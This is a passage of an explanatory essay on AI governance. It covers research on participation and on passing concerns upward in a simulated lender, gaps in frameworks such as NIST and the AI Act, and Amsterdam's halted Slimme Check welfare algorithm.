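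Earlier research had found much the same problem in universities. A review of 80 research articles on software developed with outside participants found that most projects gave those participants no power over the core objectives. Corbett and colleagues reached a similar result when they placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have. Groves and colleagues interviewed commercial practitioners who favoured public participation. Even they knew the best practices mostly in theory and rarely reported using them at work, partly because of the time and money involved.

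People can influence a system without controlling its objectives. If applicants persuade a lender to accept bank records instead of payslips, some will get loans they otherwise would not. But if the system's objective is to minimise the lender's losses, the lender may drop the change as soon as it costs money.

### From a concern to a decision

When someone at the lender does notice a concern, it still has to reach a person who can act on it. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) examined this step in a simulated consumer lender that uses NIST's framework. GPT-5.5, a language model, played four roles: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the "system owner" responsible for the AI system.

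Each role faced three problems:

- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group
- staff who had drifted from the intended way of using the system and relied on it too much

The lender used either a conventional risk-scoring model or a copilot, a language model that helps staff assess applications. Simons and Broniatowski generated five responses for each of the 24 combinations of four roles, three problems and two systems, or 120 in all, and had a language model score them.

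All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning NIST's language into suitable local tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. Their scores differed on whether this work would reach someone with authority, and whether it had "governance value", meaning that it improved the organisation's ability to notice problems, make decisions and correct mistakes.

| Role | Strong connection to authority | Governance value |
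| --- | --- | --- |
| Top executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Business-line executive | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Only 22 of the 120 responses also described a plausible way to make harm less likely or less severe. Of these, 17 concerned the scoring model and five concerned the copilot. The copilot affects which facts a loan officer notices and how the officer explains a refusal. A lender can change a score's cutoff, but it has no single number to adjust if officers start approving the copilot's draft explanations without reading the file.

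The kind of problem also mattered. The disparity between groups led to governance value in 28 of 40 responses, compared with 16 of 40 for the weakly justified refusal. Simons and Broniatowski say the disparity drew a strong response because it raised familiar concerns such as legal exposure and fair-lending rules. A single applicant who receives a poor explanation poses less of a threat to the lender, even if the refusal matters just as much to her.

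The study simulates an organisation rather than observing a real one, so its results describe how one language model answers certain prompts. The scoring also partly builds in the difference between roles, because a response scored well if the work reached someone who could change something, and a top executive is already such a person. Simons and Broniatowski therefore read the result as evidence about where authority lies, not as evidence that executives reason better. They add that the simulated staff knew unusually well who decided what. Real staff might do worse, although a real middle manager may also have a senior ally whom the prompts do not mention.

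For affected people, the choice of roles matters as much as the scores, because none of the four roles is an applicant. An applicant's objection would have to come through an employee, probably one of the lower-ranking staff who handle complaints, and in the simulation the lower roles rarely got anything decided. The value scores also largely reflected benefits to the organisation, such as preventing losses and being able to defend decisions, so a response could score well without changing anything applicants care about.

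Getting a concern to people in authority may not be enough either. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes how Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company, and her colleagues learned that a client seeking help with the company's software was involved in harming migrant families at a border. She and a co-worker drafted a letter of objection, and the issue reached upper management. A chief officer's answer was basically "do your job", and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client instead.

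This is one person's account, but it shows something the simulation did not. Francine's concern reached top management, who understood it and rejected it because they had other priorities. A better procedure for passing concerns upwards would not have changed the outcome.

### Do the frameworks require evidence of benefit?

Managers might give more weight to affected people if a framework or certificate required it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten governance instruments, including NIST's framework, the AI Act's high-risk rules, ISO/IEC 42001, UNESCO's Recommendation with its assessment methods, and two certification schemes. It found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the communities it serves. A lender could satisfy NIST, ISO/IEC and the AI Act without showing that any applicant was better off than under the old manual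 process.

They also concluded that the people most affected by AI have the least voice in these instruments. They rated "stakeholder legitimacy" as strong in one instrument, partial in seven and absent in two. UNESCO's instrument was rated strong because its method for assessing a system's ethical impact involves affected communities. Even that method does not turn what communities say into measures of success that a certifier could check.

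This comparison is based only on the documents, so it doesn't show what happens when organisations use them. A government could follow UNESCO's method and ignore every answer, while a lender with a weaker framework might listen to the people affected. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also argue for independent certification based on outcomes, and the gaps they find are the ones their proposal would fill. Still, anyone can check the central finding by looking in the documents for a requirement to demonstrate benefit.

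Such a requirement would help applicants only if they had some say in what counts as a benefit. Suppose the lender's new system cuts the average wait from five days to one minute. The lender could report this as a benefit to all 10,000 applicants, including the 400 it wrongly refuses. Applicants might prefer to count how many people got an affordable loan and could still pay their rent a year later. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want communities to help define benefit for this reason, but they don't settle what to do when borrowers, guarantors and people who never apply define it differently.

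### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam gave representatives of affected people a detailed look at an algorithm and asked for their advice. The city developed the algorithm, called Slimme Check ("Smart Check"), to help its staff choose which applications for social assistance to investigate because they may be inaccurate or unlawful. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 data points to label an application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the result. A false alarm would mean investigating an honest applicant.

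Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the consultation. At the end of 2021, the developers presented the system to the Participatieraad, a council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on work and income. They explained its purpose, its data and their analysis of bias, and answered questions. The council deliberated and, in March 2022, advised the city to stop. It gave three main reasons:

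- The model used variables such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

Advice from people outside the team led the developers to remove variables that could discriminate, which changed the information the algorithm could use against an applicant. This may have achieved less than it seems to, because other data can reveal a removed trait. A recruitment expert told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that one can test for this by trying to predict candidates' sex from the remaining data. If the prediction works, the model can still treat men and women differently.

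The consultation failed on the main point, because the council had asked the city to stop and the city instead started a pilot with real applications in April 2023. The developers could respond to the first objection by editing the model, but the second and third were to the project itself, so changing the variables could not answer them. The city had probably been working on the system for more than a year before the council saw it, which must have made stopping harder to accept than editing.

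The pilot ran until August. The city reported that the algorithm seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw also investigated the project. In describing their work, the Rainforest Journalism Fund is less cautious than the city and says that some biases remained in the pilot, including against women.

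In November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had followed the project as an adviser, recommended ending it. He argued that it inevitably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. The alderman in charge stopped development that month because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024.

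The Participatieraad therefore got the outcome it wanted, about twenty months after asking for it. Openresearch.amsterdam credits residents with a crucial role and notes that the councillors' concerns reflected theirs. This is plausible, but a pilot and an expert's advice came between the request and the outcome, and the alderman's reason matched only the first of the three objections. If the bias analysis had found no bias, the city might well have kept the algorithm over the objections of residents who thought it disproportionate. The Participatieraad was dissolved as of 2024, before the final vote.

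Amsterdam was also an unusually favourable place to try this. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the city handed over its code and documents as soon as journalists requested them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's residents could also vote for the politicians who made the final decision. Loan applicants cannot vote out a lender's board, so a lender's advisory panel would depend more on the board's willingness to listen.

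Some affected people may object to any version of such a system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on research into benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI. A consultation limited to variables and safeguards would miss this objection because it would not cover whether people want the system.

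### Do people fare better where an organisation adopts a framework?

None of these studies compares outcomes at organisations that adopted a framework with outcomes at similar organisations that did not. A simple comparison could easily mislead, because more careful organisations may be more likely to adopt a framework. Suppose lenders that follow NIST's framework wrongly refuse 6% of good applicants and other lenders 9%, but the figures were 7% and 10% a year earlier, before anyone had adopted it. The gap between the groups would then predate the framework, and both would have improved by one percentage point, perhaps because they all bought newer software.

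A fairer test would follow both groups over several years, or have the branches of a large lender adopt the framework in random order. Researchers would also need to estimate wrongful refusals the same way everywhere.

Even a clear fall in wrongful refusals would not show that applicants' values had influenced a lender's decisions, since the lender may reduce errors only to earn more interest. To detect influence, researchers would need to know which cutoff or metric the lender planned to use, before it consulted anyone, as well as what people asked for and what the lender then did. They can piece this together for Amsterdam because the residents' council gave formal advice and the city published an account of its response. A private lender has no general duty to publish the advice it receives or its response, and under the AI Act it does not have to consult the people it names as affected.
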